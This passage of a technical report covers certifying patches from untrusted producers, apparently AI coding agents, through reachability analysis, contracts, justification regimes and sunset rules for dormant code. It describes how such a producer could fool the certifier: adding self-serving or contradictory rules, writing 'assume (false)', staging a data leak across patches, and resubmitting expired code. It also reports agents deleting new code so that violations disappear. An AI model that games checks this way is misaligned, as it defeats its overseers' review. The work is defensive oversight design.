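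The certifier must also control who writes the rules. An AI producer whose patch fails could add a rule that excludes the failing case, even if nobody enforces that rule. Worse, it could submit rules that contradict each other. No setting would then satisfy M, so the analysis would discard every leak as impossible and any patch would pass. One model learned to use the same trick by writing "assume (false)". To guard against this, the certifier can require separate approval for every change to the rules and check that the settings in use satisfy them.

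The people who approve a rule have to understand the conditions involved, which is hard when a result depends on many flags. Toledo, Atlee and Xiong (2023), in *Comprehending Variability in Analysis Results of Software Product Lines*, gave 42 students questions about such results. Students who used coloured filters to highlight the results for a chosen set of configurations answered faster and more accurately than those who had only the written conditions. The students were not reviewing security rules, but a certifier could use similar filters to show approvers which settings a proposed rule would exclude.

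Relaxing a rule also requires a new check. If the team later drops the requirement to redact, perhaps to allow exports between internal databases, the code and the flags don't change, but a permitted setting can now cause the leak.

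## Reachability rules for new code without callers

Change A passes even if the certificate must cover every flag setting, because nothing calls the helper yet. A stricter certifier can check every new patch for functions without callers, then reject the patch or require more evidence.

### Marking what the entry points reach

The usual tool for this is a call graph, which records which functions may call which others. If P is the codebase and U the new patch, the certifier takes four steps:

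1. Build the call graph of P ⊕ U.
2. Mark every entry point.
3. Mark every function that a marked function may call, and repeat until no new marks appear.
4. List the functions that U adds and that have no mark.

Suppose the service has one entry point, `handle_request`, which calls `load_record`, `redact`, `send` and `export_records`. Change A adds a helper, `send_raw`, which also calls `send`. The procedure marks the five old functions but not `send_raw`, because no marked function calls it. A rule that requires a path from an entry point therefore rejects A. A rule that required only that each new function have a caller would be weaker, since two new functions could satisfy it by calling each other.

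The producer can still get around the rule by submitting the helper together with its caller from change C, because an ordinary call graph records the call but not the flag. *SCARVA* (2026), which assesses whether attackers can exploit flaws in software components, gives the example of MongoDB, a database program that includes a vulnerable copy of the compression library Brotli. The call graph shows a path to the vulnerable code, but the default configuration never selects it.

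The rule therefore has to take the settings into account. As in family-based analysis, the certifier can attach a condition to each call. Write cond(f, g) for the condition under which f calls g, and live(g) for the condition under which execution can reach g. For an entry point, live is simply true. For any other function,

live(g) = the "or", over every f that may call g, of live(f) ∧ cond(f, g)

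For the helper, this gives live(`send_raw`) = export. The improved rule accepts a new function only if at least one permitted setting makes the function's `live` condition true.

The combined patch now fails whether or not the company permits the flag to be on. If the company permits "on", the helper counts as live, so the certifier has to analyse it with the flag on and finds the leak. If the company forbids "on", no permitted setting reaches the helper, so the patch fails the rule. But the certifier must use the same permitted settings for the rule and the safety analysis. If it counts "on" as permitted when applying the rule but analyses the patch only with the flag off, the patch passes both.

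Comparing the marks before and after each patch is also useful. If the certifier had accepted A earlier, change C would leave the helper's text unchanged but give the helper its first mark. A list of functions with new marks would show the certifier that C makes old code reachable.

The result depends heavily on the list of entry points. In *Total Recall* (2024), Helm, Keidel and colleagues started Batik, a graphics toolkit, from its function for converting vector images to PNG files. Batik also contains an image browser with 966 methods, none of which can run from that starting point. A producer who could edit the list could make any function look live, so changes to it need separate approval. The list should also exclude tests. *CAPE* (2026), a system for ranking vulnerabilities, leaves test files out of its search because tests import every public function and make unused ones look reachable.

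The procedure works on whole functions, so it misses any dormant branch that a patch adds to a function that already runs. To find such branches, the certifier has to compute the condition for each statement, as SPLLIFT does.

### Missing and extra calls

A call graph can omit calls that happen or include calls that never happen. Helm and colleagues measure these errors with recall, the share of possible calls that the graph contains, and precision, the share of calls in the graph that are possible.

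Reflection, which lets a program look up code by name while it runs, is a common cause of calls missing from call graphs. Rafieian, Hicks and Wei (2026), in *Agentic Root Cause Reasoning and Localization of Unsoundness in Static Call Graph Analysis*, describe a short Java program that stores the name "Target" in a variable, looks up the class with that name and calls one of its methods. A programmer reading the code can see which method runs, but OPAL, a widely used analysis framework, resolves only names written directly in the lookup, so its call graph lacks the call.

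Function pointers cause a similar problem. A C program can store a function's address in a variable and call whatever the variable holds, and a Python program can pass functions and classes like any other value. The tool then has to work out which values the variable could have. With dynamic loading, the code that runs may not be in the codebase when the tool builds the graph.

Other calls come from outside the program. An Android app starts a background task by calling `execute`, and Android then calls the app's `doInBackground` method, so the second call doesn't appear in the app's code. *Call Graph Soundness in Android Static Analysis* (Samhi, Just and colleagues, 2024) compared the methods found by 13 analysis tools with the methods that ran when 1,000 apps were tested. On average, the tools missed 61% of the methods that ran. The tests ran only 8% of each app's methods on average, so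 the tools probably missed many more that could run.

Choosing a cruder algorithm should help by including more calls, but *Detecting Call Graph Unsoundness without Ground Truth* (Zhong, Wold and Windmann, 2026) found that such expectations often fail in practice. For example, class-hierarchy analysis allows a call to reach any class that fits the declared type, while rapid type analysis allows only classes that the program creates objects from, so the first graph should contain everything in the second. In the paper's example, a Java program calls a function from inside a lambda, a common kind of small unnamed function. The cruder analysis in the Soot framework wrongly marks the called function as unreachable, while the finer analysis in the WALA framework finds it.

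The size of the problem varies widely between programs. *On the Recall of Static Call Graph Construction in Practice* (2020) reports a median recall of 88% for real Java programs. For Jasml, a small Java tool, Helm and colleagues found that seven of eight graphs contained every method that ran, and the eighth contained 99.5% of them. A certifier therefore has to test a tool on the codebase in question rather than rely on its average score.

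The most relevant test for a certifier examines "unreachable" verdicts directly. In *When Static Reachability Says No*, Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski (2026) ran two Python programs and recorded which functions executed.

| Program | Functions | "Unreachable" according to the call graph | Of those, functions that ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| asciinema, which records terminal sessions | 134 | 123 | 113 |
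| Sublist3r, which searches for web subdomains | 98 | 24 | 19 |

These two programs are not typical. The researchers chose them because the graphs from their tool, Joern, differed from graphs that other researchers had drawn by hand. The hand-drawn graphs were also unreliable. In asciinema, both the hand-drawn and Joern graphs showed the same 66 functions as unreachable, but 57 of them ran.

A few missing calls caused many of the errors. asciinema stores the class for each command as a value and calls it later. Adding three such calls to the graph made 27 of the 113 functions reachable, and adding a call through a function passed as a default argument made another 23 reachable. A missing call also hides every function reached only through it, so a function that looks unreachable may be several steps away from the call the tool missed.

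The researchers also tried changing a verdict to "unknown" if the function or its file showed signs of missing calls. This corrected 62 of the 113 wrong verdicts in asciinema, but none of the five that concerned possible security flaws, because nothing near those functions looked unusual.

### Which error matters to a certifier

Some of these gaps are deliberate. An analysis is sound if it covers every possible execution. *In Defense of Soundiness*, a 2015 manifesto by researchers in the field, stated that they knew of no realistic whole-program tool without deliberate gaps. For example, a tool might assume that JavaScript's `eval`, which runs text as code, does nothing unless the tool can work out the text. Assuming that `eval` could do anything would be sound but would make most results too vague to use. The manifesto calls a tool "soundy" if it is sound apart from a few well-known language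 features.

This compromise is sensible for finding bugs or navigating a large program, but much less suitable for a certifier, who wants to rule out a violation. *Understanding and Analyzing Java Reflection* (2017) notes that verification requires soundness. The report of an October 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German computer-science centre, found no significant resurgence in the industrial use of sound analysis.

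An extra call in the graph can make the helper look live when it isn't. The helper then passes the reachability rule, so the certifier can't reject it under that rule. Tools that look for dead code often make this mistake. In tests for *DCE-LLM* (2025), the detector UCDetector found only 22 of 100 cases of unused code and none of 62 patterns of unreachable code. But if the certifier analyses everything that looks live, it will still examine the helper.

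If the reachability analysis misses a call, it can wrongly mark code as unreachable. A certifier that skips such code lets it run unanalysed in the real system. Refusing the code instead would only cause a false alarm. This suggests that an "unreachable" verdict can justify refusing code or examining it more closely, but never exempting it from analysis.

A "reachable" verdict also needs evidence, since one extra call is enough to produce it. The certifier can ask the producer for a test that starts at an approved entry point, uses permitted settings and runs the new function. Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski point out that a function that runs is certainly reachable. For an error handler, the test might have to simulate an error such as a full disk.

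The certifier can also restrict code that the tool can't follow. Rafieian and colleagues studied 1,459 missed calls in three Java frameworks and added warnings that appear when a framework meets a pattern it can't model. In programs not used to develop them, the warnings covered 74% to 92% of the missed calls. A certifier could reject a patch that triggers a new warning and ask the producer to write the call more directly. This may not burden an AI producer much, since a coding agent removed 30 of 47 such patterns without breaking the programs. However, the remaining missed calls triggered no warning, so new functions still need analysis even if the graph looks complete.

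### Refusing the code

The simplest response is to reject the helper until somebody needs it. The engineer in change A can then resubmit it with the transfer between internal databases, so that the certifier can check a real call with real arguments. The helper stays out of the codebase if the project never goes ahead.

Refusal makes patches larger and prevents teams from merging groundwork early. Reviewers already reject some groundwork by AI agents. One reason for rejection that *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail* (2026) identifies is that a pull request contains only setup, configuration or scaffolding and no functional contribution.

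An AI producer may also respond to a refusal by deleting the new code instead of fixing it. In *Fixed or Deleted*, Wynter (2026) planted 31 violations of project rules in 25 pull requests and had coding agents review and repair them. The largest model, working alone, got rid of violations by removing newly added code in 44 of 125 runs. The number fell to zero when a commercial checker reported the violations and also objected to deleted files, and was 17 when the objection to deletions was turned off. Wynter's company sells the checker, and the agents couldn't compile or test their work.

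Deletion is the right repair for a function that nobody needs, but it is a failure, although a safe one, when a team wants the function as groundwork. Adding a pointless caller just to satisfy the rule would be more troublesome. The certifier would then have to analyse both functions, and a human reviewer should ask what the caller is for.

### Certifying for any possible caller

The certifier can instead accept the helper if it would obey the policy whoever called it. The analysis treats the helper as an entry point and makes no assumptions about its arguments or about the state of the program when the call arrives. For a function f with arguments x and program state σ, the certificate establishes

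for every x and σ, running f(x) from σ obeys the policy

The helper receives a record and an address. If the service can connect only to internal databases, the helper cannot send a record outside, whatever its arguments, so A passes and B fails, as it does in the earlier table of rejected changes.

Rejecting B would annoy the team that wants to add payment firms, because an unused function from another project would block its work. The quickest solution is to delete the helper, so the rejection gives someone a practical reason to clean up.

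Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski treated every public function as an entry point when they analysed 20 vulnerable Python packages, but their graph missed the vulnerable code in two of them. In one, the list of entry points omitted a constructor that runs when outside code creates an object. In the other, a framework calls methods that the package marks as private. A certifier who wants to cover any caller therefore has to treat every new function as an entry point, whatever its name or visibility.

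Many helpers would pass easily. For example, a function that only formats a date can't send a record anywhere, whatever its arguments. But once the service can reach outside addresses, basic operations such as `send` would fail the check, and every useful service needs them.

### Certifying under a contract

A contract makes the demand manageable by limiting the callers. The producer could give the helper this condition:

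Pre(record, address) = internal(address) ∨ redacted(record)

The certifier then has two things to check:

- For A, the helper must obey the policy whenever Pre holds. It does, because the record either stays inside the company or contains no private details.
- For each later call, the caller must prove that Pre holds for the arguments it passes.

A and B pass. When C arrives, the certifier analyses the call with the flag on. `export_records` passes an unredacted record and an address that may be outside the company, so Pre can be false and C fails. The team can fix C by redacting the record first, without changing the helper.

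Letting an untrusted producer write the contract adds little risk. The proof for the helper fails if the contract is too weak. If it is too strong, perhaps because no arguments can satisfy it, the helper passes but no reachable call to it can pass. A later patch that weakens the contract requires a new proof for the helper, and one that strengthens it requires rechecking every caller. The list of internal addresses needs the same protection as the definitions behind the policy.

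The main danger is a call that the tool doesn't detect. Nobody proves anything about such a call, so a contract that depends on checking callers fails without warning. One fix is to put part of the condition into the helper's own code, so that it blocks sends to any address that isn't internal. The helper then complies with the policy for any caller, including one that finds it by reflection, but the program has to handle the blocked sends.

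| Response | Change A | Change C | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse code without a live path | fails | fails if submitted with the helper | teams can't merge groundwork early |
| Certify for any caller | passes while only internal addresses are reachable | may never arise, because B fails first | basic operations such as sending data fail |
| Certify under a contract | passes with a suitable contract | fails | the certifier must see every call |

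A practical certifier could first try to prove the new function safe for any caller, which should take little effort for simple helpers. If that fails, the producer can supply a contract. Without one, the certifier refuses the function. Written reasons for keeping unused code can help people decide what to keep, but they don't replace these proofs.

### How many false alarms to expect

The burden of a reachability rule depends on how often honest patches contain functions without callers. Researchers have studied AI-written pull requests in some detail, but none of the following measurements is a count of uncalled functions.

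Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Code, Less Reuse*, measured how closely new functions in 617 pull requests to one Python project resembled existing ones. The highest similarity score in each pull request averaged 0.29 for AI agents and 0.15 for humans, so the agents duplicated existing logic more often. But similarity does not identify uncalled code, because a duplicate usually needs a caller to be useful and an uncalled function may resemble nothing else in the project. *What to Cut* (2026) is closer to the subject because it covers predicting unnecessary methods in agent-written code, but those methods can still have callers.

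Survival figures are even harder to interpret, since a line can survive because it works well or because nobody ever runs it. In *SWE-chat* (2026), 59.4% of the code that agents wrote survived into users' commits, which means much of the waste disappears before a certifier would see it. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends* (Xia and Miller, 2026) followed code after merging in 182 projects. By the end of the study, 75.8% of the lines by agents and 65.6% of those by humans were unchanged, but the difference in the rate of change was not significant after accounting for project and file type.

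*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) found that 22.7% of the code-quality issues that AI tools introduced remained in the latest version of the project. The study's analysis tools examined the changed files one at a time, so they could not establish whether another file calls a function.

Like He and colleagues' figures on reversed changes, two studies of bugs provide little evidence about code that doesn't run. Xia and Miller found that bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of human lines after 180 days. Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development*, compared merged pull requests in popular Python projects and found that agents were no more likely than humans to introduce bugs.

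At the company that He and colleagues studied, each active developer submitted about 44 pull requests a month, so a team of 20 would submit about 890. If 1% of them contained an uncalled function, the certifier would have nine cases a month, which is easy to manage. At 10% there would be 89, and somebody would probably start approving them without much thought. Both percentages are invented for illustration.

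Errors in the call graph could matter more than the producer's habits. If somebody submitted asciinema as one patch, the rule would list 123 functions, at least 113 of them false alarms. A certifier should therefore try the rule on a year of past patches before enforcing it, and count how many of the listed functions were already running, later gained a caller, or were later deleted.

### "Not in execute path" as a claim that can expire

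Companies already rely on reachability when they decide which known vulnerabilities to ignore. A software supplier can publish a VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange) statement on whether a vulnerability in a component affects a particular product. One standard reason for a "not affected" status is that the vulnerable code is not in the execute path. A supplier who gives this reason is in effect claiming that the code is dormant in that product.

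Such statements can save a lot of work. Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski cite an audit in which 92% of the alerts from one kind of dependency scanner were false, and checking whether the vulnerable functions were in use removed about 62% of the false ones. But they also describe an "unreachable" verdict as an instruction to stop looking. In their own tests, all five possible security flaws that the tool marked unreachable were in functions that ran. These flaws were in the programs' own code, but any path to a vulnerable library function also passes through that code.

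A statement that was correct on publication can also become false. Suppose the customer-record service uses a library with a flawed image parser that nothing calls. The supplier correctly declares the service not affected. Months later, a patch adds profile pictures and calls the parser. The library's version and the entry in the vulnerability database have not changed, so a scanner that compares only those will keep hiding the alert. In the MongoDB example, an operator might make such a statement false just by selecting Brotli in the configuration.

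The certifier should therefore treat the statement as a finding of dormancy that applies only to one version with particular entry points, settings and permissions. Like any such finding, it should include the reason. When a patch arrives, the certifier can rebuild the graph and withdraw the statement if the vulnerable function gains its first mark. This check can't detect calls that are missing from the graph, so if a fixed version of the library exists, installing it is safer than relying on the statement.

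## Justifications and expiry dates for code kept for later use

A certifier who refuses every function without a caller will also refuse code written in good faith for later use. The engineer behind change A may really plan to move records between two internal databases next month, and will say so when the certifier objects to the helper. The certifier then has to decide how far to trust that statement. NASA, the aviation and vehicle-emissions authorities, and Apple have all had to deal with similar statements, and their rules differ in what the producer must supply.

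### Four existing regimes

NASA expects engineers who want to keep unused code to describe what it does and compare the costs and benefits of keeping and removing it. If they recommend keeping it, NASA also expects them to give a reason and explain why the code poses no risk to the mission, for example by pointing to a safeguard. In NASA's example schedule, the project plans this analysis before it designs the software. Reviewers then check the unused code at successive milestones, ending with the flight readiness review, and the team removes any that creates a risk.

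NASA also recommends unit tests that run all of the code, so the process doesn't rely entirely on engineers volunteering the information. A team that falls short has to document why and assess the risk. But this is handbook guidance with no penalty beyond removing the code. NASA's reviewers and engineers also all want the same spacecraft to work, whereas a patch certifier can't assume that an AI producer shares its aims.

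Aviation puts more weight on how deactivated code stays off than on why it is there. Under the DO-178B requirements reproduced in Johnson's *Software Development*, the design description for a system with deactivated code must explain how the developers ensure that nobody can enable it in the target computer. DO-178C has a similar requirement. Mobility Engineering's *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C* says that no justification is acceptable for dead code, which is there by mistake.

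A mechanism is better evidence than an intention because an engineer can test it. For change C, "we do not plan to turn on the export flag yet" is only a promise. The certifier could try to disprove a claim such as "the build fixes the flag at off, and operators cannot override it." That claim covers only the present build, though, because a later patch can remove the mechanism.

Applicants do much of the checking themselves. The FAA's *AC 20-115D* (2017) says they should meet every objective for their software's safety level and produce the documents that show they have. If the FAA chooses not to take part in the liaison process, the applicant can count the liaison objectives as met once it has produced certain documents. This is reasonable for an established manufacturer, but not for an untrusted producer.

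The US rules on vehicle emissions require the most detailed justifications. An auxiliary emission control device (AECD) is any part of a vehicle's design, including software, that senses something such as speed or temperature and adjusts the emission controls in response. The current rules, in eCFR's *General Compliance Provisions for Control of Air Pollution*, require manufacturers to give the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) a list of every AECD, with a justification for each and the parameters it senses and controls. If an AECD makes the emission controls less effective, the manufacturer must justify it in detail and explain why it is not a "defeat device", which the law forbids.

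The law also limits which reasons count. An AECD that weakens the controls in normal driving is a defeat device unless one of four exceptions applies:

- The official test cycles substantially include the conditions in which it operates.
- The vehicle needs it for protection against damage or an accident.
- It does no more than starting the engine requires.
- It applies only to emergency vehicles and prevents certain failures during an emergency response.

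A patch certifier could copy this approach by publishing a short list of acceptable reasons for unused code. Such a list is easier to apply consistently than a general test of whether a reason is plausible.

Manufacturers who change a vehicle during production must tell EPA what they changed, why, and how it affects emissions. They can start building the changed vehicle as soon as they give notice, although EPA may ask for tests. A manufacturer that breaks the information rules may have to submit fuller applications in later years and can face civil penalties.

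Apple's *App Review Guidelines* (2025) come closest to naming the problem, banning "hidden, dormant or undocumented features" from apps. Developers have to describe each new feature specifically and make it accessible to Apple's reviewers, who reject generic descriptions. Apple can remove a developer from its programme for egregious or repeated violations.

This rule is hard to apply to feature flags, which hide a feature that the developer can turn on later. Chris asked on Apple's developer forum whether flags were acceptable (*Section 2.3.1 of the App Store Review Guidelines and Feature Flags*). The version of the rule that Chris quoted banned "hidden or undocumented" features but did not yet include the word "dormant". Another forum member replied that a developer may turn on a feature after review if the reviewers knew about it and had a way to try it. This reply is not an official ruling,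 but it is consistent with Apple's current text. In the running example, the reviewers would test the export feature with the flag on before approving change C.

Another forum member described a developer who used remote flags to hide two features during each review and turned them on afterwards. One would have raised the app's age rating from 4+ to 17+. The other offered a free upgrade in return for a positive review, which Apple prohibits. If the account is accurate, the ban failed because the reviewers could test only the features they could see. The rule can also cause disputes with developers who say they have hidden nothing. *Waited Almost a Month, Only to Get Rejected for "Hidden Features"* says the charge did not match the developer's app, a social alarm clock, though only the developer's side is public.

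| Regime | What the producer supplies | Who checks | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA | an analysis, a reason and an explanation of why the risk is acceptable | the project's own reviews | removal of risky code |
| DO-178B and DO-178C | the mechanism that keeps deactivated code off | the applicant, and the FAA if it takes part | failure to meet the standard |
| US emissions rules | a list of all AECDs with a justification for each | EPA | fuller applications and civil penalties |
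| Apple | a specific description and access to the feature | Apple's reviewers | rejection or expulsion |

### How Volkswagen got around the list

The emissions rules failed seriously in Volkswagen's case. In 2011, EPA regulations already required manufacturers to list and justify every AECD, but Volkswagen was selling diesel cars in the United States that broke this requirement. According to the facts the company agreed with the Justice Department, its engineers had designed software that recognised the official tests' published driving cycles. During a test, the car met the limit for nitrogen oxides. On the road, the software weakened the emission controls, and the car sometimes emitted 35 times the permitted amount.

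By this report's definitions, this software was live rather than dormant, because the driving conditions that triggered it were inputs to the car. The case still shows how a dishonest producer can undermine a system of written reasons. Volkswagen's employees described their emission technology to the regulators in detail but left out the defeat device. The supervisors involved knew that they would not have obtained the certificates if they had disclosed it.

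Volkswagen also gave regulators invented reasons. Around 2014, it updated cars already on the road and told regulators the update would improve them. Its employees knew the update also used the angle of the steering wheel to recognise tests more reliably, since nobody turns the wheel during a laboratory test. In October 2014, after an outside study had found very high emissions on the road, employees gave the California Air Resources Board (CARB) false explanations, including driving patterns and technical issues.

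CARB then asked Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary, to confirm that its larger diesel engines did not have the same problem. Audi employees gave a reassuring presentation on 24 March 2015, and CARB approved the 2016 models the next day. In November, Audi admitted that those engines had at least three undisclosed AECDs, one of which met the definition of a defeat device.

Measurements exposed the discrepancy, and CARB followed up with more tests and increasingly specific questions. In August 2015, an employee made the first admission, ignoring instructions to keep the secret. According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the agency announced a week after publicly accusing Volkswagen that it would add screening for defeat devices to its checks.

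A patch certifier has an advantage over the emissions regulators because it has the source code. It can use the call graph and the flag conditions to make its own list of code that no execution reaches, and ask the producer to justify each entry. The producer can still lie about a reason but can't leave an item off the list. The analysis will miss some code, so the certifier still has to test the running system.

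### Reasons that cost nothing to write

Volkswagen's employees had to prepare their false explanations and keep them consistent, and one employee eventually revealed the secret. An AI model can write a plausible reason for a function in seconds and rewrite it whenever a reviewer objects. The Volkswagen case isn't evidence of how often models would do this, but a certifier who treats the code's producer as untrusted has to allow for it.

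A little probability shows how much the reason is then worth. Let R be the event that the producer gives a convincing reason. By Bayes' rule,

odds(honest, given R) = odds(honest) × P(R | honest) / P(R | dishonest)

If a dishonest producer can give a convincing reason as often as an honest one, the fraction is 1 and the certifier learns nothing about honesty from R. The fraction may even fall below 1, because busy engineers often write short, careless explanations for good code. A certifier who rewards polished prose could favour the dishonest producer.

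Penalties alone don't fix this. Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three felonies and agreed to pay $2.8 billion in criminal penalties and $1.5 billion in civil ones over about 590,000 vehicles, according to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, and six executives and employees had been indicted. An AI model can't pay a fine or go to prison. The certifier can penalise the company that runs the model, but that works only if the company can control what the model writes.

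A specific written justification is still useful because the certifier can compare it with the code. The stated purpose of the helper in change A is to move records between two internal databases, but the helper accepts any address. This mismatch matters whether the producer is careless or dishonest. A reviewer can avoid being swayed by a persuasive justification by working out what the code can do before reading why it exists.

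### Reasons that a certifier can check

Five additions can make a reason easier to check. Some lose their value if the producer also writes the project's roadmap (the plan of future features), because it can then invent a plan to justify its code.

| Addition | For the helper in change A | If the producer also writes the roadmap |
|---|---|---|
| A requirement | a request to move records between two databases | worthless unless somebody else wrote the request |
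| A named owner | the engineer who runs the databases | worthless unless the owner is independent and actually checks |
| A planned caller | a draft of the transfer job | weak, because the final version may differ |
| A contract | internal addresses only | still effective, because the certifier checks it |
| A date | removal after two releases | still effective, if the certifier enforces it |

A requirement is useful only if the producer can't write or edit it. The certifier can insist that the requirement is older than the patch and comes from a person, through an account the AI model can't use. But a model that suggests features to its human colleagues may persuade one of them to write the requirement it needs. The certifier should also check whether the requirement justifies this particular code. For example, a requirement to transfer data between two databases justifies a function that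 can reach only those two databases.

Naming an owner gives the certifier somebody to ask. *Feature Toggle Dynamics in Large-Scale Systems* (Tërnava, 2026) shows how Kubernetes, a system that runs software across many machines, does this for a feature flag. A comment beside the flag's definition names the owner, and another gives the release in which developers should remove the flag. An AI producer could type any name into such a comment, so the owner should confirm the role separately. The owner shouldn't be another AI agent from the same producer or a manager who approves everything.

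A draft of the planned caller lets the certifier try out the helper in its intended use. But an AI producer that can write a convincing draft can probably write the finished transfer job too, so the certifier has reason to ask why it didn't submit both together. People merge groundwork early partly because rewriting it later is tedious, but that reason is weaker for a model that can rewrite the helper in a few minutes. If the producer has a good answer, such as a database that does not exist yet, the certifier can accept the draft as an explanation but must still check the real caller when it arrives.

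The contract is the strongest of the five because its value doesn't depend on the producer's honesty. It makes the stated purpose a condition on every caller, so an honest producer can still do everything it said it would. A producer that refuses the condition has to explain what else it wants the helper for.

An expiry date limits how long dormant code can stay if the promised feature never arrives, provided that the certifier controls the clock and somebody removes the code. It doesn't show that the reason given for keeping the code is true.

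### Sunset rules

A sunset rule removes unused code or flags after a fixed date unless somebody renews their approval. A certifier could run one in four steps:

1. When it approves dormant code, it records the reason for the dormancy, the owner and the expiry date.
2. Some weeks before that date, a tool asks the owner whether the project still needs the code.
3. If nobody renews the approval, the tool writes a patch that deletes the code.
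4. The certifier checks the deletion like any other patch and merges it.

The rule also has to cover failed deletions, for example when removing the code breaks a test. If the next release can go ahead anyway, people will soon treat the expiry date as a reminder they can ignore. Blocking the release is harsher but gives somebody a reason to fix the problem.

Step 4 is necessary because deleting a flag can activate the code behind it. To remove a flag, a tool replaces each test of it with one final value and deletes the branches that can no longer run. Suppose the export feature never launches and its flag expires. If the final value is "off", the tool deletes the call to the helper, which then has no caller again and can also be deleted. If the value is "on", the tool deletes the test but keeps the call, so the service starts to export unredacted records. An untrusted producer could describe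 this patch as routine cleanup.

Renewal should require more than a written request, because an AI producer can effortlessly write a new one every month. One obvious requirement is a new certificate for the dormant code, checked against the codebase as it stands on the day of renewal. The certifier can also require the owner's personal approval, since the producer can generate text more easily than it can get human attention. Tërnava describes a "one-in-one-out" rule that some practitioners have proposed for flags, under which a team has to remove an existing flag before it can add a new one. Applied to renewals, the rule would require a team to give up one unused function to keep another.

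Some code can justifiably stay unused for years, such as a switch that shuts down a feature in an emergency. Chromium, the project behind the Chrome browser, keeps a list of flags that never expire. A certifier can allow a list like this if it approves every addition itself and requires a certificate for both positions of each flag. Otherwise a producer could avoid the sunset rule by adding its own flags to the list.

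The time limit also determines how much dormant code can build up. If producers add λ pieces a month and each piece must go after T months, then without renewals the codebase never holds more than

N = λ × T

pieces. For the invented team of 20, whose patches might add nine uncalled functions a month, a six-month limit would keep the total at 54 or fewer. At 89 a month, the total could reach 534, which is too many for anyone to review with care, so the certifier would also need a limit on new additions.

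### How long flags last in practice

Tërnava followed feature flags through the histories of Kubernetes and GitLab, a platform for developing and hosting software. Both projects intend their flags to be temporary.

| | Kubernetes | GitLab |
|---|---|---|
| Period with flags | 8 years 7 months | 5 years 1 month |
| Flags added | 603 | 3,442 |
| Flags removed | 448 | 3,038 |
| Flags still present in August 2025 | 155 | 403 |
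| Median lifespan, counting flags still present | 734 days | 185 days |
| Longest life of any removed flag | 2,305 days | 1,696 days |
| Remaining flags older than that | 8 | 25 |

In an average month, Kubernetes developers added about 35% more flags than they removed, and GitLab developers added about 13% more, so both projects accumulated flags despite having cleanup procedures. Routine editing inflated some of the totals. On one day in April 2022, for example, the Kubernetes developers alphabetized their flags, which contributed to 112 apparent additions and 123 removals. Tërnava expects that this had little effect on the lifespans.

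The oldest remaining flags had been in the code longer than any flag ever removed from the same project. One of them, which controls whether Kubernetes can scale a service down to zero copies, had been in the first experimental stage for more than 2,353 days. Tërnava calls such flags permanent in practice. They make up about 5% of the flags still present in Kubernetes and 6% of those in GitLab.

These lifespans show how long a project tends to keep both branches of a flag, whichever one is in use, not how long code stays dormant. When a flag is on for everybody, the new code is live and the old branch is dormant. In Tërnava's main example from Kubernetes, the developers had locked a flag on and planned to remove it three releases later. Until then, the "off" code stays in the codebase although nobody should be able to run it.

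In the study, a six-month expiry limit would have forced a renewal for about half of GitLab's flags and well over half of those in Kubernetes. GitLab releases monthly and Kubernetes only a few times a year, but flags in both projects typically lasted about six release cycles. A limit set in releases would therefore suit both projects better than one set in days. Because the study describes the practice of only two projects, both open-source, it doesn't establish that six cycles is a safe limit.

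A strict limit would also reduce the number of flags far more in Kubernetes than in GitLab. Kubernetes adds an average of 5.85 flags a month, so a six-month limit without renewals would leave it with at most about 35 instead of 155. GitLab adds 55.52 a month and could still have 333, not much below its present 403.

Companies have built tools to do the removal, such as Uber's Piranha, which deletes the code of flags that are no longer in use. Such tools depend on an accurate list of what to delete, which is hard to produce. *TS-Detector* (Rahman, Fei and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that looks for dead flags and other patterns, and compares its results with a manual search of five open-source projects. By the paper's count, the tool reported 168 dead flags, of which 126 were correct, and missed 20 others. Some errors arose because the tool confused flags with ordinary constants kept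 in the same file. If a sunset rule had deleted everything the tool reported as dead, a quarter of the deletions would have been mistakes.

### Where expiry dates fall short

Developers may object that they can't build large features without code that is unused for a while. Kubernetes, for example, moves a feature through two trial stages before general release, which can take years. A sunset rule allows this, but the team has to keep renewing its approval, and a project with hundreds of flags could spend a lot of time on renewals. The certifier can reduce this work by giving long approvals to code it has proved safe for any caller and every flag setting. Only code whose safety depends on staying dormant then needs short expiry dates.

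Deletion can also break working software. NASA warns engineers to check that no other process uses the code before they remove it, especially when several projects share the software. The call graph may be wrong too, as it was for asciinema. A safer procedure is to make the function report an error when something calls it, wait for a release or two, and delete it if no reports arrive. The waiting period will not reveal a function that runs only in rare emergencies, so a person should still look at anything that resembles an error handler or a safety check. If a deletion was wrong, the team can recover the code from the project's history and resubmit it for certification.

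When the producer is untrusted, the most important objection to expiry dates is that the producer can work within them. If the helper expires after six months, the producer can submit changes B, C and D in five. The vulnerabilities that Majumdar traced took a median of 58 days to assemble, so a six-month limit would have come too late for at least half of them, even if all the earlier code had been dormant. Much shorter limits would catch more cases but would make staged development nearly impossible.

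The producer can also let the helper expire and resubmit it under another name. If the certifier reads only the diff, the new version will pass for the same reason as the old one, and the sunset rule will only have added work.

Resubmission helps a certifier that checks each new function for every possible caller, but only when the function first arrives. The helper passes in change A, and the certifier doesn't check it again when change B opens the network, because B adds no functions. When the helper expires and the producer resubmits it or asks for a renewal, the certifier repeats the check with the wider permissions, and the helper fails. But if the producer submits C and D before the expiry date, the certifier has to catch the leak when those changes arrive.

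## Checking again when a flag, a configuration or a dependency changes

Change D turns on the export flag with one edit to a configuration file. If that edit needs a certificate, as a patch does, the certifier can still stop the leak. The same goes for any other activation event, meaning a change that lets more code run, lets data reach a new place or gives the program more authority, whether or not anybody edits the source code.

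The definition of dormant code used R(P, E, S, G) for all the code that can run in program P with entry points E, settings S and permissions G. Write F for the data flows that are possible in the same system, and mark the situation after the change with a prime. The change is an activation event if at least one of these holds:

R′ ⊄ R (new code can run)

F′ ⊄ F (data can reach a new place)

G′ ⊄ G (the program has a new permission)

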